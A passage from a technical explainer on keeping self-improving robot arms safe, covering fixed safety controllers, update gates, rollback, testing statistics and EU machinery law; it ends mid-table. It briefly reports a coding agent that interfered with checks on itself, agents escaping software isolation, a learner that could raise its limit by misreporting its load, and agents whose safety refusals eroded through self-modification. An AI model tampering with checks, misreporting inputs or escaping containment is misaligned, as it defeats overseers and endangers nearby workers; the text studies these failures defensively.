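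Engineers can avoid the obstacle by never letting the robot replace the checker. People then trust the checker because they have examined a fixed program, which does not have to prove anything about itself.

### Changes that preserve a proved rule

Proving that a robot will obey a rule is much easier when the robot follows a short, explicit plan and the rule concerns only which actions it takes and in what order. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, which first appeared in 2000, Gordon (2011) worked out which changes to such a plan preserve a proved rule and which require a new check.

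Each of her plans is a finite-state automaton that lists a robot's possible states, the actions allowed in each state and the state that follows. In the main example, one rover on another planet collects samples, a second carries them to a lander, and the lander sends data to Earth. A "never" rule forbids the second rover from delivering while the lander is transmitting. A "response" rule requires that the lander eventually receives after the first rover has delivered. Before the robots start work, a program called a model checker searches every state the combined plan can reach and confirms that both rules hold.

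If every action sequence a plan permits obeys a rule, the plan still obeys that rule after some of those sequences are removed. The lander can therefore delete "transmit" from its plan when its transmitter breaks without anyone having to check the rules again, but other changes are less safe.

| Change to one plan | "Never" rule | "Response" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an action or transition, or narrow its condition | Still holds | Still holds |
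| Redirect an action to a next state that the plan already allowed from there, or back to the present state | Still holds | Needs a check |
| Redirect an action to a next state that the plan did not allow from there | Needs a check | Needs a check |
| Add an action or transition, or widen its condition | Needs a check | Needs a check |

The redirections in the second row cannot make a forbidden action reachable, but they can create an endless loop, such as a rover that keeps returning to its waiting state and never delivers anything. If several robots change their own plans separately, only deleting and narrowing remain safe without a check, because a redirection that is harmless in one robot's plan can bring the robots into a new combination of states.

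For the remaining changes, Gordon saved time by checking only the part of the plan that a change could affect. She tested this on three robots with 45 states each and 12 joint actions, so the combined table had 45³ × 12 = 1,093,500 entries. After a random change to one entry, a full check of a "never" rule took 0.40 seconds on average, and the partial check took under 0.002 seconds. For "response" rules, the time fell from 0.77 to 0.09 seconds.

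The largest time saving came from a quick test for widened conditions under "response" rules. It took 6 millionths of a second, roughly half a billion times faster than the full check, which took 2,871 seconds. But this comparison overstates the quick test's advantage, because the full check found more than 12,500 violations on average, each of which may require another long search, while the quick test only shows whether to avoid the change. In the experiment where the random changes caused no violations, the full check took less than a second.

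The quick test never approves a change that breaks the rule, but it rejects some harmless ones, which is the better kind of error for a safety check. False alarms made up a third of its answers for 25-state plans and half for 45-state plans.

The method covers only a small part of what a modern robot does. It cannot handle chance in plans or deadlines in rules, so a plan that "eventually" releases a trapped hand would pass even if the release took an hour. It also doesn't suit neural networks, which have no list of transitions to delete or narrow. Like *dont-disturb* conditions, it fits best in the software that chooses the next task.

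The results also support letting learning software restrict the robot's behaviour without approval, but not extend it.

Restricting behaviour can still cause harm that the proof does not cover. Suppose a "response" rule requires the arm to open its gripper after trapping a hand, and the arm deletes "open gripper" from its plan. The rule still holds formally, because Gordon counts only sequences that continue forever, and no such sequence now includes a trapped hand. In practice, the arm can still trap a hand, and the plan then has no next step. Designers should therefore prevent the robot from deleting the actions it needs to release someone.

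### Putting the limits where the robot cannot write

The simplest form of separation is a write permission, with the operating system letting the learning software read the speed limit but not change it. This protection can fail if the operating system has an exploitable flaw or someone gives the learning software administrator rights. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 coding agent that rewrote its own program and kept versions that scored well, sometimes interfered with checks on its own behaviour. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that software isolation had failed to contain agents it was testing in July. A software barrier should not be the only protection when a robot works near people.

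Running the filter on a separate processor, the safety controller, gives stronger protection. The controller has its own memory and its own wiring to the light curtain. It accepts only motor commands in a fixed format from the learning computer and stops the arm if it receives anything else. Even if the learning computer is completely out of control, the worst it can do through this link is send dangerous commands, which the filter is meant to catch.

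The controller's program and limits can be kept in read-only storage, which can be changed only after someone moves a physical switch. This protects the stored copy, but a controller often loads the program into working memory to run it, and other software on the same processor might alter it there. Read-only storage therefore works best when the controller has its own processor.

Code signing protects updates to the controller's program. The manufacturer uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the new program, and the controller checks it with a matching public key. If even one character has changed since signing, the check fails and the controller refuses to load the program. The secret key must never be on the robot or on any computer that the learning software can reach. A signature shows only who approved the program, so if staff sign a robot's rewrite without examining it, the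 controller will accept it.

A hardwired stop, such as a relay that connects the light curtain to the motors' power and cuts it directly, has no program to rewrite. It can't calculate a safe speed or distance, but it is a good last layer of protection for a fixed arm because it works whatever the software does.

Even if all these measures work, the learner can still get around a safety limit if it controls one of the limit's inputs. For example, the permitted contact speed depends on what the gripper is holding. If the learner supplies that information, it can raise the limit by reporting an empty gripper. The controller should measure the load itself or assume the heaviest part allowed. Engineers can find such inputs by listing every value the safety function reads, including maps, clocks and tool settings, and noting which programs can change each one.

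A robot can also change its software or hardware by moving. Everitt and colleagues describe a humanoid that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. The bench arm should be unable to reach its control cabinet, reset button or light curtain, and a steel end stop can limit its reach without any software.

### ENPIRE: coding agents behind fixed interfaces

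*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, June 2026) tried part of this separation on real robots. The team, from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, let AI coding agents rewrite the code that trains robots but kept the software for running and scoring experiments fixed. They used eight stations, each with two robot arms, a computer and its own agent.

In the first stage, the agents wrote software to set safety boundaries, return objects to their starting positions and judge whether an attempt had succeeded. People assessed the results and the agents revised the software, which then became a set of interfaces that the paper calls immutable. The agents could use these interfaces but were not supposed to change them.

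In the second stage, the agents were allowed to change the training code. They read research papers, tried different learning algorithms, ran the robots and kept what raised the success rate. The team restricted their access to some measurements. For example, when an agent developed a test for fastened zip ties, it could study its failures on a reserved set of images but could not train on those images or change how the score was calculated.

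The agents reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as putting pins in a box and cutting a zip tie, with a fixed number of retries per attempt. Learning pin insertion took about 40 minutes with eight robots, compared with more than 1.5 hours with one. The fixed interfaces evidently left the agents enough freedom to learn these tasks.

ENPIRE is much weaker evidence that such interfaces can protect people. The agents helped write the safety boundaries, so any mistake that the human reviewers missed would have become part of the fixed software. Before such boundaries are fixed in place, someone should check them without relying on the agents' own tests.

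The boundaries limited the arms' positions and movements, and crossing one ended the attempt and triggered a reset. That is enough to protect a motherboard, but an arm near a worker has to stop before it crosses the boundary.

The separation was also mostly in software. At each station, one workstation ran the agent, the policy and the server that passed commands to the robot. The agent's sandbox limited it to one code repository, but it could run commands without a person approving each one and had unrestricted internet access. Agents also copied successful changes from one another, so a harmful change at one station could have spread to the other seven.

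Xiao and colleagues report no test of whether an agent could tamper with the interfaces, and they describe no means of detecting people. The robots ran unattended. They explain the gripper's force limit as a way to prevent damage to the equipment when an attempt goes wrong. The results therefore don't show whether the boundaries would hold against an agent that tried to get past them, or whether a person could safely stand at a station.

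To use this approach for the bench arm, engineers could keep ENPIRE's division between training code and fixed interfaces, but move the boundaries to a separate safety controller. The arm would run in a closed cell while an agent experimented. Before anyone worked beside it, engineers would try to change the limits from the agent's account and confirm that every attempt failed.

### When the fixed limit is wrong

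A limit that the robot cannot change may also be hard for people to correct. The speed limits for trapped hands show how serious this could be. Suppose engineers had calculated the limit for the 12 kg arm with the ISO specification's ordinary hand mass of 0.6 kg:

μ = (12 × 0.6) / (12 + 0.6) = 0.57 kg,

*v* = 140 / √(0.57 × 75,000) ≈ 0.68 m/s.

The later correction for a hand that cannot recoil lowers the speed limit to 0.15 m/s. At the old speed limit of 0.68 m/s, the modelled force on a trapped hand is about 640 N, compared with a force limit of 140 N. If the old speed limit were stored in memory that nobody could rewrite, every arm would need a new part to become safe.

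A limit that is too strict reduces output and gives workers a reason to bypass it. A frozen detector can become less reliable as the workplace changes. New overalls might make people harder for it to recognise, and new equipment might cause false alarms. Gordon notes that designers may not want to rule out an action permanently, because circumstances or the rules may change.

The robot should therefore be unable to change the limit, but authorised people should still be able to correct it. An engineer could turn a key on the safety controller, load a signed file and repeat the relevant tests. At half an hour per robot, correcting a fleet of 10,000 would take 5,000 hours of work. The manufacturer could send signed corrections over a network in minutes, but anyone who stole its secret signing key could then weaken the limits on every robot at once.

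For fixed arms, a reasonable compromise is to let the manufacturer lower speed and force limits remotely but require someone at the robot to raise them. Someone with a stolen key could stop production but could not make the arms faster. The correction for trapped hands lowers the limit, so the manufacturer could send it to every arm quickly. The remote channel must not be able to block the movement that releases a trapped hand. On a walking robot, even a lower speed limit can interfere with balance, so engineers should apply it only while the robot is seated or otherwise supported.

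## Testing each update before the robot uses it

A robot that cannot modify its safety limits can still change almost everything else about how it works. Suppose the arm at the bench practises overnight in an empty cell and learns to grasp a part in 1.2 seconds instead of 1.6, mostly by swinging its elbow wider. Engineers usually cannot prove that such a change is beneficial, as the previous section explained, so they have to test it before the worker returns.

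Nguyen and colleagues arrange the tests in sequence, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources. An update that fails any test goes no further. They wrote about humanoids, but the same sequence suits a bench arm.

### Four gates for a faster grasp

The first gate limits the size of the change, so that people can notice a harmful update and reverse it. Engineers could feed 10,000 recorded situations to the old and new policies, and reject the new one if any commanded speed differs by more than 0.1 m/s. They should compare commands rather than the neural network's weights, because a small change in the weights can cause a large change in motion. Ten updates of 0.1 m/s each could make the arm move 1 m/s faster, so engineers also need to compare every candidate with the last fully tested version.

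The faster grasp then runs in a simulator or a learned world model, where simulated workers lean in, reach across the bench or pull back late. These tests can show whether the wider elbow swing would hit someone, without putting a real worker at risk.

The next gate covers the protected set. If *a*ₖ is the arm's score on safety-critical behaviour *k*, the update passes only if

*a*ₖ(new) ≥ *a*ₖ(approved) for every *k* in the protected set.

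One score might be the share of trials in which the arm releases a trapped finger within half a second. If an update lowers the score for one behaviour, neither a higher score for another nor a faster grasp can make up for it.

The last check is whether the robot's new behavior matches what people want. The arm may have learned to save time by pulling away before the worker has a firm grip on the part, which breaks no speed limit but is not what she wants. Nguyen and colleagues consider this check especially important when a robot writes its own reward, because no person may ever have examined that reward. Engineers could show the worker the new motion and ask whether it suits her.

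People can also pause all learning, restore an earlier version and block changes to chosen parts, such as a validated walking controller. Unlike the gates, these controls still help after the robot has started using an update.

### When the simulator no longer matches the robot

An unsafe update can pass a simulator test if the simulator's model doesn't match the real robot. Suppose the model assumes that the arm brakes at 5 m/s², so that it stops from 1.0 m/s in 100 mm. A new grasp that leaves 110 mm in which to stop before the worker's hand would pass the test. If a worn joint means that the real arm brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs 125 mm to stop, and the gripper travels 15 mm too far. A replacement gripper that is 40 mm longer than the one in the model would overshoot by 30 mm even if the arm braked at 5 m/s².

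Nguyen and colleagues treat this drift as a source of harm that is absent in software agents. They would let the size gate shrink after a gripper change, because the world model is uncertain about grasps with the new gripper. The robot would be allowed only small corrections at first, and larger ones as practice makes the model's predictions more reliable.

This works if the uncertainty estimate is right. Gradual wear in a joint is harder to notice than a new gripper fitted by a technician. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for verifying robot policies, warns that a failure detector calibrated on some tasks can lose its statistical guarantee on others. When a policy scores its own actions, the score measures how familiar the actions look, not whether the task succeeded.

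Engineers should test the simulator before they use it to test an update. The arm could make ten standard stops in the empty cell with its heaviest load. If the longest stopping distance exceeds the simulator's prediction by more than a set margin, engineers should correct the simulator and retest recent updates that relied on it. If the longest stopping distance exceeds the one the safety filter assumes, the arm should not work near anyone until someone repairs it.

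### Forgetting as a safety failure

When a robot learns something new, it can lose behaviour it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. This is a safety problem when the lost behaviour protected people. An average score can hide the loss, as it can with a retrained detector.

Suppose engineers test the faster grasp in 1,000 situations, including ten in which a worker is crouching to the arm's left. The old policy handles 900 of the other 990 correctly and slows down in all ten crouching cases. The new policy handles 950 of the 990 correctly but slows down in only two of the crouching cases. The overall score still rises from 91.0% to 95.2%.

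The protected-set rule would reject this update. Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid that enforces such a rule, and they regard it as largely an open problem.

A robot sometimes has to discard what it has learned, such as the old gripper's reach and strength after a gripper change. The protected set should therefore list outcomes, such as "releases a trapped finger within half a second", and leave the robot free to change how it achieves them.

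Engineers also have to decide how much random variation to tolerate, because two tests of the same policy rarely give identical scores. If they let each update score one percentage point below the version it replaces, the score could fall 20 points over 20 updates without any update being rejected. Comparing every candidate with the same approved version prevents this decline.

### What working gates have caught

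Some robots already test updates before using them, but mainly to protect performance. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of self-improving robots, names two systems, RPG and HarnessPAI, that, before accepting a change, retest the robot on tasks it could already do.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, built a gate into ROBO-COP, a robot-arm system that learns from its own work. A language model directs the arm by combining scripted motions with calls to a learned policy. When the system has trained a new policy, it proceeds as follows:

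1. It tries the new policy on the skills it was meant to improve, and falls back on the old policy or a scripted motion if that fails.
2. It checks that overall task success has not dropped by more than a set margin.
3. It checks that skills added by earlier updates still work about as well as before.
4. A language model reviews whether the new policy achieved what it was trained for.

In simulation, the gate rejected 5 of 12 candidate updates. The system averaged 73.8% success on ten tasks, compared with 64.8% when its policy never changed and 65.8% when it retrained on a fixed schedule and accepted every result.

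The team also ran the system on three real tasks. On one, it accepted an update, and success rose from 35% to 70%. It rejected an update on another and did not train on the third. When the researchers forced an update on the third task, success was 20% instead of 40%. Each rate came from 20 tests, so the difference was four successes against eight, which could easily be due to chance.

ROBO-COP's gate would not protect the worker at the bench well. It checks an old skill only if the new policy has used that skill often enough during the trial, so a rarely needed protective behaviour could go untested. The arm also runs the trial while doing its job. A robot that works near people should try out an untested policy in a closed cell.

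Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) compared a gate, which tests updates before installation, with rollback in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*. They trained simulated arms to put a peg in a hole, and secretly damaged 12 updates over four runs by adding random noise to the networks. The gate ran the old and new versions for 30 episodes each and accepted the new one if its average reward was no more than 10% lower. Rollback installed every update, then restored the previous version if reward fell more than 15% below its recent level.

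The gate stopped all 12 damaged updates, but the team had made the damage large enough to exceed the threshold. The gate also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged candidates, and nobody knows how many of those were improvements. Rollback caught nine of the 12 damaged updates. It missed the other three, all in one run, because their losses of 6% to 13.4% were within the permitted 15%. In a further test, rollback reacted to somewhat milder damage in 5 of 12 trials and never to the mildest damage.

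An update gate needs to test both reward and safety violations. A gate that tests only reward has the same weakness as the average score for the faster grasp, because losing a rare protective behaviour might reduce reward by just 1%, or raise it. A gate that tests only safety violations can approve an update that leaves the robot barely moving. Qin and colleagues also built a filter that removed at least 98% of violations on five of six tasks, but it did so by replacing nearly all the policy's commands with no movement.

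### Misevolution in software agents

An update can weaken safety even if nothing in its training looks dangerous. Shao, Ren and colleagues call this misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). They examined four things that software agents can change. These agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as writing code.

- Model: language models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves became less safe in every case tested.
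- Memory: a coding agent saved strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming problems. Its refusals of requests for harmful code then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.
- Workflow: another system rearranged its own steps over 20 rounds to score better at coding. Its refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.
- Tools: agents could make a tool for a harmless task and reuse it in a riskier one. Across eight language models, the second task went unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average.

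The new workflow produced three answers and picked one. It tended to pick the most detailed, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful. A reviewer who read only the workflow would probably have approved it, because it looked harmless.

The team built the tool tests around known security weaknesses, so 65.5% is not the rate to expect in everyday use. None of the agents had a body, and refusing to write malicious code is a different behaviour from slowing down near a hand. The results are most relevant to robots that plan with a language model, since they may also save strategies and rearrange their steps.

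Safety declined gradually over 200 steps of self-training, but it can also fall suddenly. The safety of a customer-service agent with a memory stayed stable for 50 rounds and then collapsed by round 60, after the agent had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Engineers who tested a robot after every twentieth change could miss such a collapse for weeks, so they should run the protected tests after every lasting change, including a change to memory.

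Simple remedies helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, compared with 99.4% originally.

### How much a test can prove

Suppose a robot runs for *n* hours without a dangerous failure. If such failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ*n*). This chance is below 5% when λ is greater than ln 20/*n*, so with 95% confidence the rate is at most about

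3/*n*.

| Record without a dangerous failure | Hours | The rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| One robot for a week | 168 | One in 56 hours |
| 100 robots for a week | 16,800 | One in 5,600 hours |
| 100 robots for a year | 876,000 | One in 292,000 hours |
| 100 robots for 3.4 years | 3 million | One in a million hours |

The last row corresponds to the limit for performance level d. It assumes that the robots run day and night and that the test hours resemble real work, because hours with nobody near the arm provide little evidence of how safe the arm is around people. One dangerous failure during the test would raise the required test time to about 4.7 million hours.

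The recorded hours may no longer count after the policy changes, because they tested different behaviour. If the 100 robots receive a new policy every week, no version runs long enough to get past the second row.

A fixed safety function avoids most of this problem, because the evidence that it works remains valid after an update as long as the arm still brakes, reaches and carries loads as the engineers assumed. The update gate then has to check those assumptions, which is much easier than showing that a new policy fails less than once in a million hours.

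Repeated updates create another statistical problem. Suppose each harmful update has a 1% chance of passing the gate. Over 200 harmful updates, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

To keep the total chance at 5%, the gate could let through only about one harmful update in 3,900. Engineers can measure a gate's miss rate by planting harmful updates, as Qin and colleagues did. But catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 22%, even if the trials are independent.

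The 87% figure also assumes that each update has an independent chance of being detected. If none of the tests includes a crouching worker, every update that harms only crouching workers will pass. Engineers should therefore add new situations to the tests as well as more repetitions, and hide some of the situations from the learning system so that it cannot train for them.

### Releasing an update in stages

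Some harmful updates will pass the tests, so each release should expose few people at first. The new policy, with its faster grasp, could start by calculating commands without sending them to the motors, while the old policy controls the arm. This shows where the two policies' commands differ, but not what the new commands would have caused. The new policy could then run in an empty cell, next beside one worker who knows about the change, then at ten benches, and finally across the fleet.

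If an update causes one harmful contact per 1,000 hours of operation, 1,000 robots running continuously would cause about one an hour. A one-week trial on ten robots running continuously would produce about 1.7 contacts on average, with an 81% chance of at least one, so it would probably reveal the fault before the wider release. If the update causes one contact per 100,000 hours, the same trial has less than a 2% chance of revealing it. Releasing an update in stages therefore limits the harm from common faults but cannot show that there are no rare ones.

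For each update, the engineers should log:

- the versions of the policy, perception software, memory, planning code and body model
- the data and reward behind the change
- every gate result, including those of rejected candidates, and who approved the release
- which robots received it, and when
- protective stops, filter interventions, contacts and near misses afterwards
- measured stopping distances, repairs and replaced parts.

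The log should include rejected updates because repeated attempts make it more likely that a harmful update will pass. If a harmful update has a 1% chance of passing and the robot submits 20 variations of it, the chance that at least one passes is about 18%.

The log must also resist tampering. In *ARC-2*, a draft framework for supervising robots after approval, Eide and Holt (2026) recommend trusted timestamps and methods such as hash-chaining. In a hash chain, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Recording one reading a second for five years produces nearly 160 million entries for each quantity measured, so engineers need to plan the storage.

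### When and how to roll back

Some events justify rollback at once, such as a contact above the force limit, a missed protective stop or the failure of a protected behaviour. Others justify it only when they become unusually frequent. If the filter normally intervenes twice in 100 hours, eight or more interventions would occur by chance in only about one 100-hour period in 900, so eight is a reasonable trigger. A threshold of four would cause a false alarm in about one period in seven.

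Rollback must restore parts that work together. ROBO-COP's memory, for example, may contain advice to avoid the learned policy because a rejected candidate kept dropping things. If the system restored the old policy and kept that advice, it would avoid a policy that worked. ROBO-COP therefore marks such advice as unverified after each decision. On the bench arm, engineers should also check that the old version works with the current hardware, since it may have learned with a gripper the arm no longer has.

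The bench arm should load the earlier version only after it has come to rest. Eide and Holt distinguish withdrawing a robot's permission to work from stopping it physically, because a robot that stops halfway through lifting a patient may cause the harm the stop was meant to prevent. Unless there is an immediate danger, the arm should therefore put down its part before stopping.

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that restoring software does not repair a damaged object. It does not heal an injured hand either, so requiring each update to pass tests before release is more valuable than being able to roll it back quickly afterward.

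### Calculating the safety-regression rate

Nguyen and colleagues propose a measure of how often a changing robot breaks its protected constraints. Over *T* update steps, the safety-regression rate is

σ(*T*) = (number of steps at which the robot was outside its permitted limits) / *T*.

Suppose the arm goes through 50 updates. After update 12, it no longer slows down for a person on its left, and nobody notices until update 16 restores the behaviour. The arm was outside its limits after updates 12, 13, 14 and 15, so the share of updates that left it outside its limits is 4/50, or 8%. Counting only the update that caused the fault would give 1/50, or 2%, so a report should state which method it uses.

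The rate has some weaknesses as a target. A manufacturer could halve it by issuing 50 trivial updates, and an hour-long fault counts as much as a month-long one. Engineers should therefore also report the share of working hours that the robot spent outside its limits, and how serious each fault was. The rate also includes only faults that someone found. Even if 50 independent updates truly had no faults, the long-run rate could still be nearly 6%.

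### Full recertification or a check of what changed

Full recertification repeats every test on the whole robot. It gives the strongest evidence, but a manufacturer cannot do it for every weekly update. Checking only what changed is quicker, and it works well for ordinary software, where engineers can compare two versions line by line. However, comparing the numbers in two neural networks does not show which behaviours have changed.

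Eide and Holt suggest measuring how far the robot has moved from its certified baseline. They treat the baseline as a region *B* that contains every approved state. If *S*(*t*) is the robot's state at time *t*, the distance is

Δ(*t*) = the smallest distance from *S*(*t*) to any point in *B*.

For example, if the arm's certificate allows its elbow to swing up to 300 mm from the bench's centre line, a grasp that swings 280 mm has a distance of zero from the certified region, and one that swings 340 mm has a distance of 40 mm. For a robot that keeps learning, the region can include a pre-approved envelope of changes that the robot may make freely. Eide and Holt take this idea from the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices. The robot's permissions can narrow automatically if there is evidence of drift, but only people can widen them.

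The framework also monitors the workplace. If new shelves bring people closer to the arm, its certificate may no longer cover the conditions it works in, even if the arm behaves exactly as before. The remedy is to recertify the arm for the new conditions or revise the conditions in which it is allowed to work.

Eide and Holt judge a robot by its worst confirmed behaviour, not its average. They don't count a single bad reading until it is confirmed, because otherwise sensor faults would slowly strip a long-serving robot of all its permissions. Any confirmed failure that leads to recertification is made into a compulsory test.

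The draft contains no evidence that this works. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not tested the framework on real or simulated robots, have no data for setting its thresholds and have not fully defined the distance. An engineer would still have to decide, for instance, whether 40 mm of extra elbow swing counts for more than 0.1 m/s of extra speed. The framework is a useful list of what to monitor, but it does not justify skipping tests.

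Measuring how an update changes a robot also requires a version that passed every test to compare it with, and such versions may be scarce. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) used a language model to help assess 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria.

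A partial check is reasonable when the update stays inside an approved envelope and the safety functions are fixed and separate. It should still include the whole protected set, because retraining a grasp can affect any behaviour that uses the same network. Full recertification is safer when a change affects a safety function or its inputs, the brakes, the tools or where people stand. The law may also require a new assessment in other cases.

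The faster grasp swings the elbow 40 mm outside its envelope, so the automatic gates alone should not clear it for use at the worker's bench. The engineers would have to check the separation distances for the wider swing, or have the arm learn a grasp that keeps the elbow inside the envelope.

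## Meeting the law and safety standards

Before a manufacturer can sell the arm in the European Union, the arm must meet legal safety requirements, even if it has passed the engineers' tests. For some machines, an outside organisation must check that these requirements are met. Suppose a manufacturer proposes a version of the bench arm that uses a camera and a trained neural network to detect the worker and trigger the protective stop, although a certified light curtain would be safer. An assessor then has to know which rules bind the manufacturer and which are voluntary.

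The binding text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027. Robot arms placed on the EU market before then must comply with the 2006 directive it replaces, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Annex III of the regulation lists the mandatory health and safety requirements.

Technical standards are voluntary. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer that uses another technical solution must show in its technical file that the solution meets those requirements.

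### When an outside assessment is compulsory

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* summarises the six exceptions, listed in Part A of Annex I, for which a third party must take part in the assessment. Two concern safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One covers safety components sold separately, such as a camera system that any robot maker could buy, and the other covers systems sold only as part of a machine. For a built-in system, the compulsory assessment covers only that system, so the assessor of the bench arm would examine its person detection but not its gripper.

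The European Union explains in the regulation's preamble that such systems depend on data, are hard to inspect, act autonomously and connect to other devices, all of which can make harm more likely or more severe. The arm does not need a third-party assessment just because its manufacturer bought and installed a detector that has already passed one.

The third party is a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products. The manufacturer can choose between three procedures:

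- The notified body examines the design as a type, and the manufacturer then ensures that every arm matches it.
- The notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's full quality system.
- The notified body examines each individual arm, which may suit a custom-built cell.

A manufacturer that chooses the type examination must tell the notified body about later changes that could affect compliance. This would be a heavy burden for a manufacturer whose detector retrained every week.

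Suppose a certified light curtain triggers the stop and the learned policy only plans hand-overs. The policy performs no safety function, so neither category applies, however often the policy changes, and the manufacturer may do its own assessment of the arm. The arm must still meet every relevant requirement in Annex III, and the risk assessment must cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the way it intends the arm's behaviour to evolve.

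### Whether a frozen detector is "self-evolving"

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". A detector that keeps learning while in use clearly has it, but it is unclear whether the term also covers trained networks that stay fixed during use, as most do.

Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) argues that the deciding factor is a system's ability to adapt, whether the system used it before or after delivery. Under this broad reading of the regulation, a network that had finished training before the manufacturer installed it would need a third-party assessment. Intertek is a testing company that sells help with complying with the regulation, and its view does not bind authorities or courts.

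Under the narrow reading, the law covers only systems that can still change after training. The preamble supports this reading by excluding software "incapable of learning or evolving", which seems to describe a network frozen after training. But the same sentence describes the excluded software as programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, and nobody programmed the network's rule for recognising a person. The European Union's stated reasons for requiring third-party assessment also partly apply to a frozen network, because it depends on its training data and is hard to inspect.

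The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better. Intertek points out that a fixed network can respond to patterns it has not met before, but doing so does not change the network. The purpose of the rule favours the broad reading, because a detector can miss a crouching worker whether or not it is still learning.

The choice of reading matters most for a detector built into the arm.

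| | Keeps learning | Frozen, broad reading | Frozen, narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold separately | Notified body | Notified body | Notified body, unless the maker follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement |
| Built into the arm | Notified body | Notified body | Manufacturer may assess it |

The last column is based on Part B of Annex I, which lists devices that detect people but, unlike Part A, does not mention systems built into a machine. Under either reading, a frozen detector sold separately would probably need assessment by a notified body for now. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, reports that no harmonised standards under the regulation cover AI yet.

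The European Commission has released part of its official guide to the Machinery Regulation without the chapter on AI in safety functions, according to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* by IBF Solutions, a company that sells compliance software. The Commission's expert group approved four other chapters on 5 November 2026, and the Commission released them as a temporary and partial publication. The AI chapter was left out because the drafting group had not fully agreed on it.

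Even the finished guide will be non-binding, as officials confirmed at the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). In a discussion of seat belts, representatives of EU countries added that courts would ultimately follow the legal text. Until the question is settled, the manufacturer of an arm with a frozen detector should either use a notified body or record why it believes it does not need one. An outside assessment seems worthwhile even if the narrow reading is right, because it is hard to prove that a detector rarely misses people.

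### What the arm's control system must do

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III sets requirements for control systems. They apply whether or not a notified body is involved, though some apply only to machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic. The checks in the right-hand column below are examples of what an assessor could ask to see, and the European Union does not prescribe them.

| Requirement | Possible check at the bench |
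|---|---|
| Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during learning, if this could create a hazard | Try to raise the speed limit from the learning computer |
| The control system must not make a self-evolving machine act beyond its defined task and movement space | Command the arm to leave that space |
| Protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command | Cover the camera, then unplug it |
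| A self-evolving machine must be able to record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep the data for one year | Ask for the records behind a particular stop |
| The machine must be able to log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload | Compare the log with the software on the arm |
| People must be able to correct a self-evolving machine at all times to maintain its safety | Load an authorised correction |

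The rule on settings comes close to legally requiring a hard constraint, because the manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment, and learning may not change them in dangerous ways. The machine must also remain correctable, so no limit can be made impossible for anyone to change.

The limit on task and movement space depends on how the manufacturer defines them. A task defined as "handles parts near a worker" would allow almost anything, so an assessor should ask for boundaries that a test can check, such as the 300 mm limit on the elbow's swing, and for a list of the tools and parts the arm may pick up. A fixed filter or a steel end stop is much stronger evidence of compliance than a learned habit of staying inside the boundary.

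The regulation also does not specify what counts as data on a safety decision. A detector that makes 30 decisions a second makes about 950 million in a year of continuous work. Storing 100 bytes for each would take roughly 95 gigabytes, but adding a 100-kilobyte image to each would take another 95 terabytes. A record of only "no person detected" would not help an investigator find out why the arm struck someone. A practical solution is to keep every result, but images only from the seconds around stops, contacts and near misses.

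The manufacturer must be able to use this record to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, but the section gives an injured worker no right to see it.

Some requirements are worded as absolutes. For example, errors in the control system's logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations", but no one can prove that a detector will never miss a person. Under Annex III, if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. A manufacturer that relies on this provision to justify its camera would have to explain why it did not use a light curtain.

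Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, requires the manufacturer to identify safety-critical software and data and protect them against accidental or deliberate changes. The arm must be able to show which safety software is installed and collect evidence of any intervention in it. Signed updates and tamper-resistant logs can help meet these duties.

According to IBF Solutions, the guide's new chapter on control systems covers only two points of section 1.2.1: resistance to outside influences (including attacks) and the log of interventions and software versions. Manufacturers therefore still have to interpret the rules on learning, movement space and decision records themselves.

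### When a change makes someone the manufacturer

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for it, including a new conformity assessment. Consumers who modify a machine for their own use are exempt. Under the European Union's definition, a change is substantial only if all of these conditions hold:

- It happens after the machine has been sold or put into service.
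- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to alter the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Software changes count as well as physical ones. Applied to the bench arm, the definition gives these results:

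| Change | Substantial? |
|---|---|
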